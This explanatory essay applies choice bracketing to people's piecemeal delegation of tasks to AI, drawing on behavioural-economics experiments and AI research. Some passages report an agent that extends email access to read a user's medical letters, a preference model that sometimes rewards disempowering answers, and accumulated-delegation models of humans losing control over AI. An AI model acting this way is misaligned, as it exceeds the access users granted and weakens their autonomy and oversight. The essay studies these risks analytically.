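# Narrow choice bracketing in decisions to delegate to AI

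## What choice bracketing is, and what handovers to AI add up to

Choice bracketing is how a person groups choices when evaluating them. Someone who brackets narrowly evaluates each choice as if it were the only one, while someone who brackets broadly evaluates a set of choices by their combined outcome. Psychologists and economists have studied the difference for more than forty years, mostly with choices about money, work, food and risk. They have often found that people choose differently when they face the same choices separately rather than as a set.

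People may also judge decisions one at a time when they give work to AI. Someone who has a chatbot rewrite an email on Monday and compare insurance policies on Tuesday is making a series of small decisions about what to delegate. Each can look sensible, and nothing makes the person consider their combined effect. However, the idea that people judge these decisions separately is inferred from older experiments, in which subjects chose among gambles, desserts and shopping baskets and never decided whether to give a task to a machine.

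### One cigarette, or a year of them

*Choice Bracketing* (Read, Loewenstein and Rabin, 1999) introduced the term "choice bracketing" for a pattern that earlier researchers had studied under several names. One of its examples is a smoker. As Wong and Feldman (2025) retell it in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, one cigarette a day seems to do little harm compared with the satisfaction it gives. But a smoker who thinks of the same habit as 365 cigarettes a year has to consider a year's damage to their health, and may no longer want today's cigarette.

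Multiplying by 365 multiplies the pleasure along with the harm, so the change in the smoker's answer needs explaining. Perhaps the smoker rounds the harm of one cigarette down to zero every day, and so ignores it until someone describes the whole year. Or perhaps the harm from today's cigarette depends on how many came before it, so nobody can work it out without looking at the others. Economists call this second possibility interdependence, meaning that the harm or benefit of one choice depends on which others the person has made. A more careful smoker could correct the rounding error by looking at a single cigarette, but under interdependence even a careful smoker has to consider the others.

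Read and colleagues mainly argue that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices by the person's own standards, because it lets people consider all the consequences of their actions, and that people often fail to bracket broadly even when they easily could. They also argue that bracketing more narrowly leads to better decisions in some situations. So "narrow bracketing" describes how someone evaluates a choice, without implying that they are making a mistake.

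Brackets also come in more than two sizes. Wong and Feldman give the example of a doughnut after work, which a person can think of as one doughnut, five a week, twenty a month or 260 a year, and they point out that researchers have never settled where "broad" begins. The boundary will be just as unclear with AI, where a person might consider together today's requests to a chatbot, everything handed over during one project, or everything handed over since opening an account.

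Ellis and Freeman (2020) define the terms formally in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*. Suppose a person faces several menus at once, picks one option from each, and receives the sum of her choices. Let the function *u* rank outcomes by how much she likes them.

- A narrow bracketer picks from each menu the option *x* with the highest *u*(*x*), as if the other menus did not exist.
- A broad bracketer picks the combination whose sum has the highest *u*.
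- A partial-narrow bracketer gives weight to both. From each menu she picks the *x* that maximises α·*u*(*x*) + (1 − α)·*u*(*x* + *y*), where *y* is the sum of her picks from all the other menus. The weight α runs from 0, which is broad bracketing, to 1, which is narrow.

The same *u* appears in all three lines, so a narrow bracketer has ordinary preferences and sees each option accurately. Her mistake is to behave as though she were choosing from one small list, when her real choice is among all the combinations that the lists allow.

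### A pair of gambles

The best-known demonstration is older than the term. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two decisions on one questionnaire and told them to examine both before answering either. One decision was about gains:

- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, and a 75% chance to gain nothing

The other was about losses:

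- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, and a 25% chance to lose nothing

When choosing between gains, 84% of the students took the sure option (A), and when choosing between losses, 87% took the gamble (D). 73% chose both A and D, and only 3% chose both B and C. The 73% is almost exactly what we would expect if each student's two answers were independent, since 0.84 × 0.87 ≈ 0.73.

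Adding up the outcomes shows what is wrong with choosing A and D. A student who picks them gains $240 for certain, then either loses nothing on D and keeps the $240, or loses $1,000 and ends up $760 down. A student who picks B and C loses $750 for certain, then either wins $1,000 on B and ends up $250 ahead, or wins nothing and ends up $750 down.

| Pair | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
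| A and D (73% of students) | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C (3% of students) | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The odds are identical, and B and C together leave you $10 better off whether you win or lose, so no attitude to risk gives a reason to prefer A and D. Economists say that B and C together *dominate* A and D. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people each pair already combined into a single gamble, all 86 chose B and C.

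The missing $10 comes from paying to avoid one gamble and then accepting another. B is worth $250 on average (a quarter of $1,000), so a student who takes A gives up $10 on average to avoid a gamble with $1,000 between its best and worst result. That is a reasonable price for certainty. But C and D are worth the same on average, a loss of $750, and a student who then takes D accepts a new gamble with the same $1,000 spread, so they no longer have the certainty that justified giving up the $10.

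Tversky and Kahneman explain the two separate preferences with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risky options. People measure outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and each further dollar counts for less than the one before. A gain of $240 therefore feels like more than 24% of a gain of $1,000, which favours the sure gain. A loss of $750 feels worse than 75% of a loss of $1,000, which favours the gamble. People also give likely outcomes less weight than their probability warrants, which strengthens both preferences. These tendencies produce a dominated result only when people apply them to each choice separately instead of to the combined gambles.

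A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern, and Wong and Feldman later reproduced the original result with an American online sample. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people treat many simultaneous decisions in ordinary life as separate, and that in complicated cases, such as choosing an investment portfolio, people could not combine the options without a computer even if they wanted to.

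Researchers disagree about how to distinguish bracketing from related concepts. Tversky and Kahneman classify the gambles as framing, the way a person conceives of a problem, which depends partly on its wording. Ellis and Freeman treat mental accounting, the sorting of money into separate budgets, as bracketing by category. Wong and Feldman report doubts about whether bracketing is a separate phenomenon.

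### What counts as a handover

Asking the same question about AI requires a unit to count. The unit here is the handover, which is one decision to let an AI system do a task or make a choice that a person would otherwise have handled. That person is the principal, the economists' term for someone on whose behalf another acts. Three everyday cases show how much a single handover can contain.

A tenant asks a chatbot to rephrase her blunt reply to her landlord. She reads the new version, likes it and sends it. She has handed over the wording of one message. The chatbot has no access to her accounts, and tomorrow she can go back to writing her own replies.

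A baker wants a company to run his payroll. He asks an AI system to recommend one, gets three names with a paragraph on each, and signs with the first. Formally the choice was his, but *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it was his in practice. It takes up a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole drew between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that human approval can become a rubber stamp when people are under pressure or have many cases to get through. These points describe what can happen and don't establish how often it does, but they show why a signature is a poor test of whether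 a handover took place. The baker handed over the search and the shortlist, and if he barely read the three paragraphs, he handed over the choice as well.

The third case is a woman who gives an AI agent, a program that carries out many steps without further instruction, access to her email account and tells it to deal with routine requests. She makes one decision, and the agent may take hundreds of actions as a result. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyses this kind of commitment. The person delegating usually has to do so before she knows which problems will arise, so she cannot check the agent's answer to each. She can instead weigh how well it will perform across the range of problems she is likely to face, and delegation can be rational even if she would handle some of them better herself. A more capable agent will also face different problems. For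 example, an agent has to decide whether to accept a refund only if it can send replies as well as draft them.

Granting access to an account therefore works much like setting a standing rule, because one decision settles a class of later cases. To judge it sensibly, the woman has to think about many future emails together, which is already a fairly broad bracket. She may still give no thought to the calendar she opened to another agent last month, in which case she is judging broadly within one handover but narrowly across handovers.

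Handovers differ from the gambles in two ways. The students had both decisions on one page, whereas handovers arrive over weeks or years, and the principal cannot know the later ones when she makes the earlier ones. That probably makes it harder to consider them together. The gambles also paid only in money, which made it easy to judge the choice of A and D. The results of handovers have no such common measure, so it is harder to tell whether a combination of them is a mistake.

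### What the total could measure

The cumulative total is the combined result of all of a person's handovers, including effects that no single handover shows. For example, if a bank confirms every large payment with a code sent by email, an agent with access to only the bank account can't complete a large payment, and an agent with access to only the email has no payment to confirm. An agent with access to both can empty the account. Someone who carefully examined each permission separately would have found a safeguard each time.

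At least four things could go into the total:

- the share of decisions that AI makes
- the skills that the principal keeps, meaning what she can still do unaided and how well
- the access that she has granted to accounts, files and money
- the cost of taking tasks back, in time, fees and relearning

The share of decisions may be the hardest quantity to define, though it looks like the easiest to measure. The baker's choice of payroll company counts as a human decision if the test is who signed, and as an AI decision if the test is who chose. A simple count also gives a reworded greeting the same weight as a two-year contract.

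The four can change independently. If the tenant has the chatbot rephrase every message she sends for a year, AI will have settled the wording of nearly all her correspondence without her granting it any access. Her own writing may get worse over that year, though it may not if she still drafts everything herself first. The woman with the email agent grants much more access in one afternoon, while her skills stay the same. She can revoke the permission in a minute, but that won't restore any skill she has let lapse in the meantime. For the baker, the contract matters most. His single handover hardly changes the share of decisions, but leaving the payroll company early may be expensive.

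*Behavioural feasible set* says that theories of delegation in organisations assume the organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. Someone who hands over tasks one by one presumably makes a similar assumption, that she can always stop. The harder it is for her to take tasks back, the less true this is, and it can get harder without any new handover because she is out of practice.

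Because there are four measures and no rate of exchange between them, most totals will be harder to compare than those in the gambles. A person who hands over more may save more time and keep less skill, and whether that is worse for her depends on what she wants. Dominated totals can still occur. For example, someone might install three AI tools over a year, each for a different chore, and give each one full access to her email, when any one of them could have done all three chores. She would get the same help as from a single tool, but would expose her email to three tools instead of one. Each installation would be reasonable as a separate decision, but the set would be worse than another she could have had, which is about as close as everyday AI use comes to choosing A and D.

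The total has to include the gains, too. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation*, AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions, and help people who cannot find or afford a professional. The paper stresses that delegation should be compared with what would have happened otherwise. A shopkeeper who never learned bookkeeping and could not pay an accountant would otherwise have kept her receipts in a shoebox, so she loses no skill by letting an AI system keep the books.

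The same paper also raises the concern that a few AI developers could nudge the values of very many people in the same direction. This effect adds up across whole populations. No one person's handovers produce it, and a user would not see it even if she carefully considered all of her own handovers together.

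## The case that separate approvals produce a total the person would refuse

Suppose the tenant who had a chatbot soften her reply to her landlord likes the result. Over the next year she lets it plan her meals, choose her dentist and write her side of a quarrel with her sister, each time for a good reason. If someone had asked her at the start whether an AI system should make most of her everyday decisions, she would have said no, but she only considered them one at a time. According to this argument, ordinary AI use can lead people to delegate more in total than they would have agreed to if asked about it all at once.

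In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this view to individual users. They call an interaction disempowering if it moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically hers, or actions that go against her values. They argue that one such interaction may look innocuous, but the effects compound. Someone who acts on a judgement that isn't her own ends up in circumstances that reflect it, and she makes her next decision in those circumstances. Over the years she can drift far from her values without noticing, much as people can in a relationship.

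Their data come from 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The nearest match to the tenant's story is a group of users who had Claude write their romantic messages. These users asked for the next line 50 to 100 times or more in a single conversation, and apparently sent the lines with little or no change. Elsewhere in the data, some people regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But they regretted particular messages, and we can't tell whether anyone was happy with each line but unhappy with the courtship as a whole.

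Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not measure the compounding, which remains an argument. If a user had a hundred conversations that were each harmless, the study would count them all as harmless even if their combined effect was not. So it isn't very reassuring that severe distortion of beliefs, the most common severe form, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

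### The argument in steps

The full argument has six premises. Some are about AI, one is about psychology, and one is about what the person values.

1. Opportunities to hand something over arrive one at a time. (AI)
2. The benefit of each handover is immediate and visible. (AI)
3. Its cost is small, comes later and falls on other tasks. (AI)
4. Nothing displays the sum. (AI)
5. A person who meets choices in this form judges each one by itself. (psychology)
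6. By her own standards, the costs of the whole outweigh its benefits. (values)

It follows that she can accept every handover and still reject the cumulative total.

The psychological premise may hold even where the claims about AI products fail. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the dominated pair of gambles even when they saw both decisions together. If people decide what to delegate to AI the way those students chose gambles, showing them the requests side by side would not be enough to make them consider the total. This inference about delegation is drawn from choices about money.

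The argument applies only to someone who would mind the combined effect of the tasks they hand over. This premise about values is the easiest to overlook. Two people could hand over the same tasks with the same effects, and one might be delighted because she never liked making choices such as which dentist to see. Critics say that most handovers are ordinary offloading of this kind, no more sinister than using a map.

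If the total is bad by the standards the tenant started with, at least one handover was a mistake on a full accounting. The total is just the handovers added together, so if each had left her better off, counting all its effects and given the handovers she had already made, the total would have too. The argument therefore supports only the claim that each handover looked right on the effects she counted.

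An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose each handover saves her five minutes but slows her down on other tasks, by three seconds for the first handover, six for the second, nine for the third, and so on. If she judges each handover as though it were her first, she always sees five minutes gained against three seconds lost, so she always approves it. After two hundred handovers she has saved 1,000 minutes and lost 1,005. The hundredth handover lost her as much time as it saved, and if she had stopped there she would have been about four hours ahead. The two-hundredth slows her down by ten minutes, but the delay is spread over other tasks, so she is unlikely to trace it back to that handover.

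This case depends on growth in the time she loses per handover. If the loss stayed at three seconds, two hundred handovers would take ten minutes in all, and she would be right to accept every one.

Her standards could also change along the way. If the chatbot's judgements gradually replace her own, as Sharma and colleagues fear, each handover could be right by the standards she holds at the time, while the total is wrong by the ones she held in January. This is harder to test, because if she is shown the total in December she may approve of it, and we would then have to decide which set of standards counts.

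### One prompt, one rating, one permission

The design of AI products gives some support to the premises about how handovers arrive. A chatbot answers one request at a time, and the user sees the benefit within seconds. A typical chat window doesn't show what the user's requests over the month add up to.

The ratings that companies collect are narrow in the same way. People rate what the assistant has just done, usually before they know how the advice turned out. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also tested a preference model, a program developers use to train assistants by predicting which answers people will prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it still sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

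Training on such signals could therefore produce assistants that please people with each answer but serve them badly over a year. Developers now also train models on written principles, which may weaken the effect. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer, in which case some of these users might look at the total and be content with it.

A safeguard that checks decisions one at a time can miss the combined effect of many small ones. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support human agency, includes a test in which a user asks the model to make an important life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says she will act on the answer. The model passes if it declines to decide for her. In early trials, models declined so consistently that the benchmark's designers added reasons for the model to decide,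 such as the user's stress. An assistant could get a perfect score on this test and still make many small decisions that together settle a large part of someone's life, because none of them is important enough to make it decline.

People who use AI agents approve actions as well as answers. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accept 97% of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval.

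These figures fit the argument that people approve separate actions without considering the total, but they would look much the same if people judged plans and single actions equally strictly. A plan has many steps, and users may object to any of them. If they objected to each step at the same 3% rate, independently, they would reject a sixteen-step plan about 39% of the time. Most single requests are also for safe, routine commands, so some of the high approval rate is what we should expect from careful users.

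Anthropic reports that 62% of users have avoided some separate requests by either bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for commands in Bash, a program that runs typed instructions. In October 2026 the company announced that most Claude apps would soon stop asking about each action by default on several subscription plans. Instead, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

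Some agents are already moving away from asking for one permission at a time. A standing rule replaces hundreds of approvals, and a user who never changes her settings may not even choose that rule herself. Nothing then prompts her to think about the many cases it covers.

However, fewer approvals need not mean less attention. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users moved towards automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They may have stopped reading every request because they had found a better way to supervise. This is some evidence against the idea that users approve out of habit and stop watching, at least among programmers, who can often see quickly when an agent has gone wrong.

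### What an approval is worth

The argument so far assumes that the person actually decides on each handover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference", a range of decisions that people come to accept without further scrutiny. Someone in that zone keeps authority over a task in name but loses any moral connection to its result.

An approval can also cover more than the person had in mind. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of ways people's dealings with agents go wrong, lists the gradual extension of permissions beyond the purpose for which a user granted them. Take the woman who gave an agent access to her email to handle routine requests. Three months later she asks it to find dates for a holiday, and it reads the letters from her doctor to see when she is free. She approved the access and the holiday search but never considered them together,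 so her total now includes a use of her doctor's letters that she did not accept even as a separate item.

Both points make it more likely that she would object to the total if she saw it. They also make narrow bracketing a less complete explanation, because a person in the zone of indifference doesn't weigh even individual choices. Showing her the total might help in either case, but someone who has stopped reading individual requests may not read a summary either.

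### Accumulated delegation and the loss of control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same reasoning to institutions, where the stakes are higher. It describes a pathway called accumulated delegation, in which people and institutions transfer important decisions to automated systems that seem more capable, efficient or reliable. Each transfer may be reasonable, but together they can weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, revise objectives or change how they use AI, until people have formal authority but no effective influence.

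Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The outcome they fear also requires the permanent loss of every realistic way to reverse the delegation. A principal can object to her total on much weaker grounds. She might dislike how much she has handed over even if she could take all of it back tomorrow.

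Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that delegation to AI might become hard to reverse. In Sahoo's scenario, governments have access to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, and institutions cut back on human deliberation because it is slow. Officials who deliberate less get worse at it, which makes further delegation look sensible, until nobody has the expertise to contest the systems' decisions. Sahoo expects the process to go unnoticed because people could defend each step as a rational response to technical constraints.

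The paper puts this into a simple model. Let *C* be an institution's capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, and *D* the share of its decisions that it makes without human deliberation. From one year to the next,

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − δ*D* − α),

where δ is the rate at which delegation wears capacity away, and α is a further loss that applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. *D* in turn rises as *C* falls. Sahoo sets δ at 8% and α at 9%, drawing on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss. An institution that delegated everything would then lose 17% of its capacity a year and have about 6% left after fifteen years. In Sahoo's simulations institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 with the most cautious settings.

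Much of this follows from the equation, which has a term for losing capacity and none for regaining it. An institution that keeps delegating even a small fixed share of its decisions therefore eventually loses almost all its capacity. The simulation estimates how long the decline would take if capacity worked like this. It can't show whether training, practice or new staff would offset the loss, and it doesn't include individual users.

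A similar loop could form for one person. A good answer gives the tenant a reason to ask again, and the more she asks, the less she practises deciding for herself, which makes asking again even more sensible. A bad assistant would break the loop, because its mistakes would lead her to rely on her own judgement again. If this is right, the risk of an unwanted total is greatest with assistants that give good advice, where each separate approval is easiest to defend.

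Sahoo rejects the idea that the problem is misallocated attention. An institution in the model may know that preventing a disaster would do more good than responding to a visible crisis, and still fund the response because its incentives reward that. Seeing the total more clearly would not change its decision. There is more hope for the tenant, because in the argument about individuals she keeps saying yes because she doesn't see what her approvals add up to, and would choose differently if she did.

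## The cases against: separate judgement is sensible, or competition sets the total

Seeing her total might not change the tenant's choices, for two reasons. She might be content with the total, because judging tasks one at a time usually serves people well. Or she might dislike it but carry on, because other people's choices leave her few alternatives.

### One day at a time

Even Read and colleagues accept that narrower brackets sometimes lead to better decisions. Koch and Nafziger (2016) credit them, among others, with the idea that narrow goals, such as a daily work target, may help people control themselves.

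A student might want to write five paragraphs a week without AI, to stay in practice. If she sets a weekly target, she can let a chatbot write Monday's paragraph and promise herself to catch up on Tuesday. If she keeps postponing, she will have all five paragraphs to write on Friday. If her target is one paragraph a day, skipping Monday is a failure she can't undo later in the week.

Economists who model goal-setting treat a goal as a reference point, so falling short of it is painful. A weekly goal lets a good day make up for a bad one, which reduces the pain but also the motivation. Daily goals have a drawback too, since a student who is ill on Monday misses that day's goal through bad luck.

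This is a good reason to keep to a limit day by day, but the student chose her limit by thinking about her writing over a much longer period. She bracketed broadly when she set the limit and narrowly afterwards. The tenant never set one, so she has nothing to measure one more request to the chatbot against, and it looks as harmless as one more cigarette. Judging each day separately makes self-control harder for her.

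### The cost of paying attention

Considering all the handovers together also takes time. In the earlier invented example, someone made two hundred handovers and would have been about four hours better off stopping at a hundred. Two hundred handovers form 19,900 pairs. Spending a minute on each pair to check whether one handover made the other take longer would require more than 330 hours. She would be right not to check, even though she would lose about four hours.

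Some economists have built models in which narrow thinking is a reasonable response to limits like these. In *A Theory of Narrow Thinking* (2021), Lian describes a person who makes each decision with different information in mind. When the tenant chooses a dentist, she doesn't think of what she asked the chatbot last month. She does her best with what she has in mind each time, but her decisions are poorly coordinated, like those of a team whose members can't talk to one another.

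Kőszegi and Matějka, in *Choice Simplification* (2020), assume that attention takes effort and work out what a sensible person would ignore. If several goods can substitute for one another, as cinema and concert tickets can, she may set a budget for the whole group and stop reconsidering it. The model isn't about AI, but someone could treat delegation similarly. She might let AI handle her paperwork and nothing else, without weighing up each form. That would give her some of the benefit of a broad bracket with very little thought.

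Rules like this also make limited attention a weaker excuse. Once the person in the invented example had noticed how her losses were growing, she could have used a simple count to decide when to stop, without examining any pairs. Limited attention justifies skipping an exhaustive search, but it is a poor reason to ignore a number that an app could show her without any effort on her part.

It also doesn't easily explain the choices people made in Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, which involved only two decisions on one page. Perhaps the students didn't think imaginary money was worth a minute of arithmetic. If so, we should expect people to take more care when more is at stake. People also lose little by considering each handover alone when their handovers barely affect one another.

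### Maps, calculators and the gym

According to the offloading objection, delegating to AI is another example of something people did long before chatbots existed. They follow directions from a phone, leave long division to a calculator and let doctors choose their medicines, and few seem to regret it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students whether they would prefer to live in a world without navigation apps such as Google Maps. Only about 5% said yes, even though these students had presumably let an app choose their route many times, one journey after another. However, the question didn't mention their sense of direction. Some may have lost part of it and thought the apps were worth it, and others may never have noticed the loss.

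Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to think that AI is different. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to understand when and how to use it. AI systems can increasingly do both. However carelessly someone decides whether to use a navigation app for each journey, the only skill she can lose is finding her way. A general-purpose assistant has no such natural limit, so people's contentment with navigation apps is weak evidence about what they would think of delegating much more in total.

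Doctors are a closer comparison, since they use judgement across many kinds of problem. But most people see a doctor only occasionally and make their other decisions themselves, while the tenant's chatbot is available for those decisions too.

A person could also avoid a bad total by choosing the right tasks to hand over. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches public policy at Harvard and the University of Toronto, offers a test in The Guardian's *Should You Use AI for a Task?*. He compares AI to a forklift, which is the right tool for moving heavy objects at work but useless at the gym, where the purpose is to lift the weights. Schneier suggests using AI for a task if it has to be done and nobody cares how, provided the AI is reliable and secure. If the way of doing it matters at least as much as the result, using AI probably makes no sense. He counts the policy memos he assigns his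 students as gym tasks, because the world doesn't need more memos but writing them develops skills the students will need later.

This test already relies on the wider view, at least about skills, though it looks like a defence of separate judgement because a student can apply it to one task at a time. One memo makes almost no difference to how well she writes, so she has to think about her whole career to recognise it as a gym task. As Schneier says, the improvements are subtle and easy to miss. As with the daily target, she thinks broadly about a kind of task and then applies the answer case by case.

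The test works less well for tasks that are part work and part practice. A commenter on Schneier's essay argued that most tasks are mixed, and gave the example of a programmer who reads code to find and fix a fault, and learns how the program works along the way. If she classifies every such task by its main purpose, she will label them all as work and hand them all over to AI. She then makes the same mistake as the smoker, because she ignores the small amount of practice in each task. The test also leaves out the access that tasks give an agent. Paying bills and sorting email are both work, but an agent that does both may be able to empty a bank account.

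Schneier explains the distinction to every class, and his students still use AI for their memos. He thinks they are overworked and expect to look bad in comparison if their classmates use AI and they don't. A student in that position may understand the total and still feel she has no choice.

### The railway at Ithaca

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described how many small purchases can lead to an outcome that none of the buyers wanted. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example. In the 1950s, a passenger train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all seasons and weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so many people travelled by car, plane or bus when they could. The railway didn't earn enough to continue, and commuters were dismayed when it closed the line in May 1959.

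Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". Travellers decided whether to make each journey, but nobody asked them whether the trains should run at all, which the railway had to settle in a single decision. Kahn argued that consumers can lose out because they make each choice in too narrow a context. As a test, he imagined asking residents how much they would each pledge a year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. If they would have pledged more than they actually spent, the difference was the size of the market failure. Kahn thought he would have pledged more than he spent.

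This is partly narrow bracketing, since a traveller who compares the train with her car every morning may never consider what it is worth to have a train available in a blizzard. But one traveller may be unable to save the train even if she brackets as broadly as she can. Suppose a thousand travellers each spend $60 a year on tickets and would pay up to $150 to keep the train, which costs $100,000 a year to run. Together they value it at $150,000, so it ought to survive. If one of them adds up her journeys, sees the danger and buys another $90 of tickets, revenue rises from $60,000 to $60,090 and the railway still closes.

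The travellers could save the train only by acting together. People who delegate to AI could face the same problem. Someone might let an AI system prepare her tax return in ordinary years and rely on a local accountant for the difficult ones. If enough of the accountant's clients do this, he will close his office. Each client then loses an option she wanted to keep, and she could not have predicted this from a display of the tasks she had handed to AI.

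### Products that people use and wish away

Kahn relied on introspection to judge whether people would have voted for a different total. Bursztyn and colleagues measured something similar for TikTok and Instagram, in experiments with more than a thousand college students in 2023. They put three questions to the users of each platform:

- How much would we have to pay you to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else keeps theirs?
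- How much would you need if we had also asked all the other participating students at your university to deactivate theirs?
- Would you rather that everyone taking part, including you, deactivated or that nobody did, and how much is that worth to you?

| Average value of four weeks' use | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Own account, others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Own account, others asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
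| Everyone's accounts together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative figures mean that, on average, users would pay to have everyone leave, including themselves. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

The sign changes because of what happens to people who stay out. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a person gets from using a free product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) what she gets from not using it. Economists usually measure the benefit to a user as *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), which takes everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Bursztyn and colleagues instead measure *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0), which compares using the product with a world in which nobody does. They say a person is in a product market trap if the first measure is positive and the second is negative. If we set *u*(0, 0) to zero, the TikTok averages imply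 that *u*(0, *X*) is about −$79. Being the only one without TikTok is therefore about $79 worse than having no TikTok on campus, and users spend time on the app to avoid that loss.

These students could see without help that they would prefer a campus without the platform, but they used it anyway. Among Instagram users who wished it didn't exist, 76% gave fear of missing out as a reason for staying. For navigation apps, where being the only non-user has little social downside, the value stayed positive even when the question covered everyone's use.

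The dollar figures are less certain than they look. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. The researchers promised a campus-wide deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but the deactivation never took place, so participants were valuing something they had not experienced. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, far below the 60% from the question about deactivation. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57%.

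### Parents and premium chatbots

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues later applied the idea to AI in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). They asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a premium AI model for their child's education. The subscription was worth $60, and the parents' answers could determine whether they received it. Each parent gave four prices, for cases in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than 60% higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case.

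The researchers also told about half the parents that high-school students with access to GPT had later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. This was close to showing them the cumulative harm, since it described the result of a semester's use rather than of a single homework question. On average, these parents went from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting it to damage them, yet they offered almost the same price for the subscription as parents who had read only about AI's benefits. They were, however, more likely to favour a ban, with 57% saying they would prefer that no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

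Many parents were therefore willing to pay for their own child to use AI even though they would have preferred to ban it for every child. When the researchers asked parents who favoured a ban why they let their own teenager use AI, the most common reason, given by about a fifth, was that non-users would fall behind. In a second experiment, which left out the message about AI's benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more. This suggests that parents responded a little to the long-term harm when the researchers hadn't just reminded them of the immediate benefit.

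These parents were deciding about one product for a child, whose marks look better or worse depending on other people's marks. An adult who lets a chatbot plan her meals isn't competing with anyone. Even among the parents, social pressure explains only part of the demand. If the price they would pay rose by a little over 60% as other teenagers' use went from 20% to 80%, then they would already have paid about three-fifths of the highest price when few others used AI. A parent can still decide how much her child hands over to AI, and even a student who feels she has to use it for her essays can choose to write the outlines herself.

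### When refusing costs a livelihood

Kulveit and colleagues describe competition that would be much harder to resist. In their account, companies that insist on strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than those that let AI decide, and will lose business to them. Economies and governments serve human interests partly because they depend on human work, so as people do less of it, institutions have less reason to look after them. People may notice and want to stop this, but companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

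If competition sets the total, how much a worker delegates to AI depends very little on how she thinks about each task. Suppose a translator sees that AI now drafts everything she sends out, and dislikes it. If she goes back to translating by hand, her clients can find someone faster. The amount she delegates may even grow without her deciding to delegate more. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. Someone who never learned a skill never faced a decision to hand it to AI, so she has none to regret.

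The argument is about incentives, and evidence for the whole process is hard to find. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of whether AI systems might escape human control. They left out the "passive" route, in which people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is easy to grant in the translator's case, since her clients need only an AI system that drafts well enough. The claim that people could lose their influence over whole economies and states depends far more on it.

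Competition also doesn't affect some decisions to delegate to AI. No rival gains when the tenant writes to her sister without AI, so if private decisions like hers added up to a bad total, that would need another explanation.

### What people would do if they saw the total

Suppose an app showed the tenant everything she had delegated to AI in a year, with the time saved, the skills lost and the access granted. The three accounts of her behaviour predict different responses.

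| If this is true | Her reaction to the total | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| She has been judging too narrowly | She dislikes it | She hands over less |
| Separate judgement serves her well | She accepts it | She carries on much as before |
| Competition sets her total | She dislikes it | She carries on, but would support a limit on everyone |

The limited-attention models belong partly in the first row. If she ignored the total only because it took too long to work out, showing it to her should lead her to drop the handovers that do her the most harm. She was still right not to spend hours working it out herself.

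Poor self-control could be mistaken for competition, since in both cases a person dislikes the total and carries on. Among TikTok users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40% gave fear of missing out as a reason for staying and 33% gave addiction. Someone who fears missing out needs other people to stop too, while someone who can't stop scrolling could benefit from a limit on just her own account. A researcher could separate the two by showing people their totals, then offering some a private limit and others a limit that also binds their classmates or colleagues. If people accept the private limit, competition can't be the only reason they keep delegating.

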